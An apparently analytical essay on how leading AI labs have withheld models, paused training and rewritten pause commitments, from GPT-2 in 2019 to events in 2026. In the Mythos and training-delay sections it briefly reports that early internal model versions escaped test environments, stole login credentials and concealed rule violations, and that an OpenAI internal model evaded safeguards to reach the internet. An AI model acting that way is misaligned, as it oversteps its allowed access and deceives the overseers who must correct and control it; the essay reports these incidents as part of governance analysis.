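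A delay to study a worrying AI model is also more like the recombinant DNA pause than like Nixon's decision. The biologists doing the work might have been the first people harmed by an accident, as AI developers might be. The biologists stopped without waiting for a treaty and resumed once they had agreed on precautions.

This comparison is imperfect because biologists in 1974 formed a small community whose leading members could set the rules. AI Impacts thinks scientists have the most influence early, before many people have built careers on a technology, and AI is well past that stage. The pause also worked because a laboratory that waited seven months lost little to others that were waiting too. An AI lab could not count on losing so little unless its American rivals agreed to stop and the government believed China would not overtake them all.

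Even so, a leader's pause can delay the followers. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading, because copying a technology is easier than inventing it. If Chinese labs depend heavily on American advances, as tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy.

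Incidents may also matter more than the size of the lead. The White House paused gain-of-function funding after accidents in federal laboratories, and AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and of deliberately infecting volunteers in medical trials still cite disasters from decades ago. It also found that officials who decide whether to approve medical trials tend to refuse, because they are blamed when something goes wrong and get little credit when a trial succeeds. An agency that could approve or stop the training of frontier models would probably also lean toward refusal, and it would not have to share the companies' wish to stay ahead.

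## AI models withheld by leading labs, from GPT-2 to the launch of ChatGPT

In the historical cases, governments decided whether to build or test a weapon. AI companies have more often faced the smaller decision of whether to release a model they have already built. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld finished models from the public, citing safety as a reason. A company that withholds a model can lose users and sales, but its research need not slow, so withholding is a weaker test of caution than a pause would be.

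### GPT-2, released in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, or program that learns to predict the next word in a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in plausible prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

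OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | Share of full size |
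|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Four outside research groups studied the full model before its release. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company thought a useful detector would need to catch at least 99.9 percent.

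OpenAI saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. This was weak reassurance about the full model, because OpenAI had released only the smaller versions to the public.

Other groups caught up quickly. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University with no language model experience then reproduced the full GPT-2 for about $50,000 of computing. They published their version before OpenAI released its own, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that delaying release made sense only if the model was hard to copy, and that their project showed it was not.

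However, some developers copied OpenAI's caution. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model. When OpenAI released a half-size version of GPT-2 in August, six months after the announcement, nobody had yet published a model as large as the full one. The Brown students did so soon afterwards, and still larger models were out by November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

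The delay in releasing GPT-2 did not slow OpenAI's research. During 2019 its researchers found that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of these researchers later founded Anthropic, and their team also led the training of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

### GPT-3, available only through OpenAI

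OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, about six months after the last stage of GPT-2's release, but never released the model itself. From 11 June it gave selected customers access to GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get text back.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an interface instead of releasing the model. Selling access would help pay for its research, few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and ended access for uses such as harassment and disinformation. The interface also made it harder for competitors to copy GPT-3, though OpenAI did not list that as a reason.

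OpenAI opened sign-ups for its GPT-3 API to anyone in a supported country on 18 November 2021, 17 months after its launch. OpenAI (2021) attributed this to better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. By then it had introduced Codex, a newer model that wrote computer code.

This arrangement did improve safety. OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had found and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had had their own copies. But the interface also brought in money, so GPT-3 is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have accepted a loss for safety.

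### Google's chatbot and image models

Google had a capable chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, began it as a side project called Meena, and the company described it in a 2020 research paper. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the team asked to release Meena, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project.

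Google kept improving the chatbot while withholding it. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most language models, joined the team. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and trained it with more data and computing power. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of LaMDA answering questions as if it were Pluto, but the public could not use it. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to found their own chatbot company.

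Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it later fired. Lemoine had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and says Google dropped the plan after his claim caused controversy inside the company.

Google's other motives, like its safety concerns, favored withholding its models. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users led it to express support for Hitler, and some Google employees feared a similar embarrassment. Executives worried about harm to the company's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and left Google to start a rival company, denied that Google had been cautious at all. He said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that its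 leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams". Suleyman had an interest in saying so, but the executives' own worries make his explanation plausible.

Google also withheld Imagen, an image generator announced in May 2022, citing possible misuse and bias. Smaller companies gave the public access to their image generators sooner. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March, and to everyone in September. The start-up Stability AI planned to let people use its Stable Diffusion model online before publishing the model itself, but somebody leaked it 12 days after the online version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

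### Claude and GPT-4 in 2022

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company says it finished the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, while *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, gives the date as that summer. Anthropic had about 50 employees and could have become famous by releasing Claude, but used it for safety research instead.

In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude because it worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He thought the delay gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

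Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is the clearest case from the period of a lab giving something up because it feared a race. Amodei's account makes his company look good, but it matches what Anthropic wrote in March 2023, before it was obvious how much the company had lost by waiting. Anthropic said then that it tried not to speed up AI progress, and that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

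Anthropic kept building models because it believed that safety research required large ones. Its lead was also smaller than it may have seemed, because it was ahead only of models that other companies had released. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it kept the model private until March 2023.

OpenAI spent those seven months testing GPT-4 and training it further. Some of this work reduced dangerous answers, some made the model more useful, and the same training often did both. Kevin Roose reported in a New York Times column, reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023), that by November GPT-4 was nearly ready and OpenAI planned to release it early in 2023. OpenAI may not have been training a successor in the meantime, since Altman said in April 2023 that it was not yet training GPT-5.

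### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI planned to release chatbots in 2023 that would let people try GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 its executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an older model. Roose's sources said some executives feared a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was out, and thought an early release would bring in feedback that could improve GPT-4.

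A Reuters report, which Inside Retail carried in June 2026, identifies the rival as Anthropic. It says Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022 and told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they appeared more than three years apart and agree on the fear of a rival, the timing and the rush.

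ChatGPT used an improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not yet released as a chatbot. Some employees thought people would find it boring. According to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2023), many staff who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days.

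The rumours about Claude therefore undid some of the good Anthropic had hoped to do by withholding it. OpenAI had considered launching its chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumours seem to have brought the launch forward by more than three months. Amodei may still be right that the world gained time, because a public release of Claude in the summer of 2022 would probably have started the rush even earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm finds it harder to hold back when its rivals can hide their progress. In this case, OpenAI knew that Anthropic had made progress but could not be sure that it would keep holding back.

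OpenAI was also somewhat cautious in its response. It released an older model early and kept its most capable one for another three and a half months of testing. It almost certainly had the better model, since Anthropic spent about three years catching up, according to Inside Retail. Even so, its executives did not feel secure enough to delay releasing the older model.

### Google's response

In December 2022 an employee asked Google's leaders whether they had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, as Entrepreneur reported.

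Google nevertheless declared a "code red" and sped up many of its AI products. It told one AI team in an internal memo to prioritise a response to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google said it often reassessed when to release products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect.

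Google then asked its staff to test Bard shortly before the public launch in March, and went ahead with the launch despite their criticism. One employee called it "a pathological liar", according to The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023). Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could kill.

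Google had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, so Bard was better than the chatbot its leaders had rejected in 2020. But given these warnings, Google probably released Bard because waiting had become bad for its business, not because it had solved the problems it had cited before.

### Did close rivals end the delays?

If labs wait when they are comfortably ahead and stop waiting when a rival is close, then a rival should have ended most of these delays. The record is mixed:

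| Model | Kept from the general public | What ended the delay | Did a rival prompt the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February to November 2019 | OpenAI's schedule | Probably not, though larger models were already out |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 to November 2021 | Better safeguards, according to OpenAI | No sign of it |
| LaMDA | 2020 to March 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes |
| Claude | Mid-2022 to March 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes, but mainly because a race had already begun |
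| GPT-4 | August 2022 to March 2023 | End of testing, roughly as planned | No sign of it |

Only LaMDA fits the pattern well. Google's researchers believed they had the most powerful chatbot technology available, and Google's leaders felt able to wait but stopped waiting when a competitor threatened them. However, because Google dominated search, it also had commercial reasons both to wait and to hurry.

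Claude appears to fit, but Anthropic had a different reason for withholding it. Anthropic thought the release might start a race, and that reason disappeared once ChatGPT had started one. A lab that cared only about its market position might have released Claude at about the same time, so the release date alone is not enough to tell which motive mattered more.

The launch of ChatGPT is strong evidence that fear of a rival can make a lab hurry, and it counts against the idea that a lead makes a lab patient. OpenAI had a better model that it hadn't released, but still feared a rival would beat it to market. American politicians made a similar mistake during the supposed missile gap, when they pushed for more missiles although the US was ahead.

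Five delays at three companies are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent, since the launch of ChatGPT ended two of them. The table also includes only delays that became public, so it would omit a risky model that a lab quietly released on time or quietly cancelled. Nobody outside the labs knew how large their leads were, so it is impossible to check whether longer leads went with longer delays.

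The labs worried mostly about spam, disinformation, bias and bad advice, and none halted its research to deal with them. These cases cannot show what a lab would do if it feared losing control of a model and had to stop training to stay safe. A lab might take that danger more seriously, but it would also give up much more by stopping.

Google changed course and hurried because ChatGPT was popular enough to threaten its search business, not because of a new technical advance. Rivals at larger companies said the model behind ChatGPT was not especially new. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot months earlier, but it flopped and did not start a race.

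## How labs have released and tested models since ChatGPT

After ChatGPT, a lab that waited to release a model could lose paying customers as well as publicity. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Within about two years, some testers had only days to check OpenAI's new models for dangerous abilities.

### Less time for testing

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to launch it in May. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4 had six months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that o3 was among the models with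 shortened testing and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI was still training GPT-4 during those six months, and automated tests can now do in days what once took people weeks. But the Financial Times' sources also said that tests had become less thorough and had fewer people and resources, which automation does not explain.

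OpenAI had just lost first place on Epoch AI's list to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it regained first place with o3 five days after the Financial Times story. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lab in a close race cuts its precautions, but it doesn't show what a lab would do with a lead, because OpenAI didn't have one.

Labs have also released models before publishing reports on their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report comes late, outsiders cannot look for gaps in the tests until the public is already using the model, though the lab may still have run the tests before release.

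### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic held back its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the company was ahead. The model was general-purpose but turned out to be unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It also solved every task in Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, so the test could no longer measure its limits.

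| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Opened an early version to its own staff after a 24-hour review |
| 7 April | Announced the model and gave it to selected partners |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners that got access to its Mythos model in April, including Apple, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. By the time of the announcement, Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

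The public waited 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got the model, or nine weeks after its announcement. Anthropic would have spent some of the 15 weeks on ordinary testing, so nine weeks is probably closer to the delay caused by the hacking risk. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from finding that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version.

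The public version, Fable 5, was also limited. It blocked attempts to hack infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology. Anthropic has kept this division in later models, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved users, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. The public therefore still can't use some of the abilities that worried the company in April.

In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). This was about six months after the partners got access to Mythos and four months after its public release. The lead gave defenders time they would not have had if a Chinese lab had matched Anthropic in April. This is some of the best evidence for the argument about leads, because Anthropic used part of its lead to reduce a danger before others could create it.

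### Why withholding did not slow Anthropic down

Anthropic used Mythos internally throughout. Its staff worked with the model for six weeks before the public knew of it, while Anthropic was developing its next models for general release. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic came to use Mythos quite broadly, often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than with earlier models.

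This internal use had its own risks. Early versions broke out of restricted test environments, stole login details and covered up rule violations, according to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved versions that only Anthropic had. Keeping the model from the public could not prevent those incidents. The 24-hour review before wide internal use, the first Anthropic had required, was meant to prevent them.

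A lab would normally use a new model internally whether or not it sold access to it. If the lab withholds the model, rivals' researchers cannot use it, and Chinese labs cannot train their own models on its answers. The lab can also use the computing power it would otherwise need to serve customers for research. It loses sales, but its technical lead may grow.

The size of this effect depends on how much the model speeds up research. If a model made its developer's research 20 percent faster, the developer would do 18 weeks' work in 15 weeks, a gain of three weeks on rivals without such a model. Anthropic's danger threshold is a model that compresses two years of progress into one. At that speed, the developer would do 30 weeks' work in 15.

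Anthropic judged that Mythos was below the threshold. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the company's research. It held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Only Anthropic had detailed records of how its staff worked, so outsiders could not easily check the conclusion.

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule aimed at this problem. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The rule is experimental, and its direct effect on the lab's progress is small. If a model made research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait would set the lab back by less than three days. The wait would matter more if models sped up research several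 times over, which is the situation Amodei says he wants to prepare for.

### Restricted release as marketing

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that Anthropic's marketing department "is called 'existential risk.'" Trent was writing about Amodei's call in September to slow the whole industry, but says Anthropic has followed this pattern since its founding. Trent argues that the warnings attract customers and lawmakers, and that the rules that follow protect the companies already in front.

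In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, argues that Anthropic faced a more specific danger with Mythos than OpenAI did with GPT-2. He says OpenAI held back GPT-2 out of general caution because it did not know what the model might do, whereas Mythos could have given any customer working attacks on nearly all major software. Simon Willison, an independent developer, also thought the restriction necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

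Dozens of organisations had Mythos and could test its abilities, so Anthropic would have found it hard to invent the danger. But even if the danger was real, the publicity was valuable and made up for some of the lost sales. The stronger the case for restricting Mythos, the weaker the decision is as evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept a loss. A company that released a tool for breaking into banks and power stations would have faced lawsuits and a furious government, so a lab that cared only about profit might have waited too.

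Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in its system card. This supports the view that the company held the model back by choice, but it also means the framework would not require it to do so again.

### Delays to training

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further than withholding models and delayed training new ones. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

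Anthropic's delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the finished model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead.

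Anthropic may have lost less time than this, since labs also improve models after pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that lying so publicly would be a serious risk, because an employee could expose it. A third thought that OpenAI's delay had been about as long. If so, Anthropic knew when it announced its delay that a close rival had recently lost similar time, which makes slowing down easier in the race models discussed earlier.

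It is too early to know whether Anthropic will keep to the delay if a rival pulls ahead in December. Even so, the delay is the clearest case of a leading lab choosing to slow development without an accident forcing it to.

An opposing view is that labs' leads are too short for longer delays. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then "burn its lead" on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then. A six-week pause would use up all of it, and the other labs would carry on without Anthropic.

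### Has Anthropic given up its lead before?

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that his company had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial chunks of its commercial lead to follow its mission. He linked to a post of 21 October in which he had listed nine costly decisions from the past year. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had accused Anthropic of failing to live up to its principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises both men's lists. Sorting Amodei's nine decisions by what each one cost gives this result:

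| Decision | Main cost to Anthropic | Did it give up part of its lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Backing California's safety law, SB 53 | Political risk | No, the law binds rivals too |
| Strict biological safeguards | Some sales | Slightly, in the usefulness of its products |
| Holding back Mythos | Months of sales | Yes, in the market |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for regulation | Political risk | No, the proposed rules would bind rivals too |
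| Its dispute with the Department of War | Relations with the government | No |
| Supporting export controls | Political risk | No, they protect the national lead |
| Refusing customers under Chinese control | Sales | No, this makes copying harder |
| Publishing long safety reports | Staff time | Very little |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Money | No |

Amodei's claim about lost revenue is fairly well supported. The system card confirms that Anthropic ran automatic filters on biological questions, and Constantin reports Amodei's complaint that rivals use the strictness of these safeguards to win customers from Anthropic. But Amodei gives no figures, so readers can't check how much business Anthropic lost.

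Amodei's claim about the commercial lead rests mainly on Mythos. He wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding it back, and the dates in Anthropic's and Axios' accounts support this. The delay in releasing Claude in 2022 is an earlier example, though outside the year his list covers. Two cases in four years, plus the training delay, are fewer than "many points", but more than other leading labs can show for the same period.

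Mowshowitz reached a mixed verdict on Anthropic in October and repeated it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances outsiders cannot see sometimes force its decisions.

Several decisions on Calvin's list sped up development. Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, started designing its own chips and spent heavily on using AI to accelerate its research, and Claude now led 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business decisions that predated his call to slow down. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of hypocrisy, but it also means that Anthropic was speeding up development while it was making its sacrifices.

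Calvin also objected to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's strategy, which he calls a race to the top, is to set an example that customers and recruits then press other companies to follow. He says it works best for a company that is ahead, but still works to some extent for one that is behind. A company that believes this has a safety reason to protect its lead as well as a commercial one, and the second reason does not weaken as AI becomes more dangerous. In February 2026, the month Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, Amodei acknowledged in an interview that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

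### How outsiders grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people.

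The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which favours labs that write long reports. They also predate Mythos and both training delays. The institute has campaigned for a pause and may grade more harshly than others would, but this should not change the companies' ranking much.

According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. In its safety report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successor models it released in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It also described the new models as the strongest at hacking it had ever released.

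## Written promises to pause and what became of them

No published rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos in April 2026 or to delay its next model in November. But labs have also promised in writing to pause under stated conditions, which should leave executives less room to decide in the moment whether caution is worth it. The exact wording matters because a lab that judges for itself whether the conditions apply can usually keep its promise without pausing.

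### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

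OpenAI's promise to step aside for another project applies only when OpenAI is behind. If it stepped aside, the leading lab would lose a close rival and could slow down more easily. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and the two would have to agree on terms. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, still cited the promise as one of the things that kept the company's incentives sound.

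OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. By late 2026 Anthropic could have argued that it did, since it was telling investors that it expected AI to double the pace of its own progress. But a company is unlikely to admit that its main competitor is both ahead and safer.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise in its 2018 Charter, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. On that view, helping one rival to finish first would be a mistake even if the rival were careful. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise.

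### The six-month pause that nobody promised

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter (reproduced in Stein-Perlman, *FLI open letter*, 2023) asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every lab working at that level. They wanted a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

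No lab agreed to the pause, so there was no commitment to break. The letter also didn't explain how a pause would be verified. According to Altman, OpenAI was not training GPT-5 that April, but it had not promised to hold off for six months. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after the letter appeared.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made written safety commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, among them.

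At the AI Seoul Summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining the risks they considered intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model below those limits, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies were to publish their limits before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

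The Seoul commitment covers both development and release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals do not pause. As written, it is stricter than most of the frameworks the companies later wrote. However, each company sets its own limits and judges its own safeguards, and none faces a penalty for breaking the commitment. No signatory has announced that one of its models crossed the company's limit for intolerable risk.

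### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one called for. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the duty as covering both development and deployment.

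Some readers doubted it from early on. A contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on LessWrong, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic would probably not pause in practice. The company also kept changing the terms, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect on the duty to pause |
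|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI's ability to copy itself and operate independently no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically; it led to more tests | Same duty, one trigger fewer |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below | Same duty, less fixed in advance |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Same duty, easier to meet |
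| February 2026 | Rewrote the policy | Delay owed only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | Added that it might consider pausing in other situations too | No new duty |
| July 2026 | Clarified that AI doubling the pace of research would not count if other causes of slower progress cancelled it out | Trigger harder to reach |

Many of these changes had sensible reasons. Anthropic had found, for example, that testing every three months made its staff favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. But Anthropic made every change itself, and a promise that a company can rewrite at any time binds the company only while it still agrees.

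### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic came closest to triggering its promise in May 2025. After testing its new model, Claude Opus 4, the company could no longer rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed that line, but it applied stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, as a precaution. These included filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

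Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with the safeguards already running, and announced no pause in training or delay to the launch. The promise worked as a deadline for having the safeguards ready, and the company met it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the launch, restated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, which was more likely to happen through clever prompts than through theft.

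That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the timing makes Opus 4 weaker evidence that the promise could constrain Anthropic. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic might have had to improve its security further or postpone the launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether its security already met the old standard.

### What the other labs promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two danger levels. A model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them during development too. OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would announce any adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

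In the summer of 2025, OpenAI began treating models as High capability in biology under its safety framework and released them with added safeguards. That July it also postponed a downloadable model, which it released about three weeks after the planned date. This is the closest OpenAI has come to a delay under the framework, although the company said the model needed more safety tests, not that it had hit a limit.

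In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were not required. Controlplane Labs, a blog on AI policy, compares such disputes with how Anthropic rewrote its safety policy the same month. It concludes that both companies changed or reinterpreted their rules and that neither delayed a model.

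Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, called for stronger security and a review of the safety case when a model reached a critical capability level. In the February 2025 version, Google presented some of these measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other companies did.

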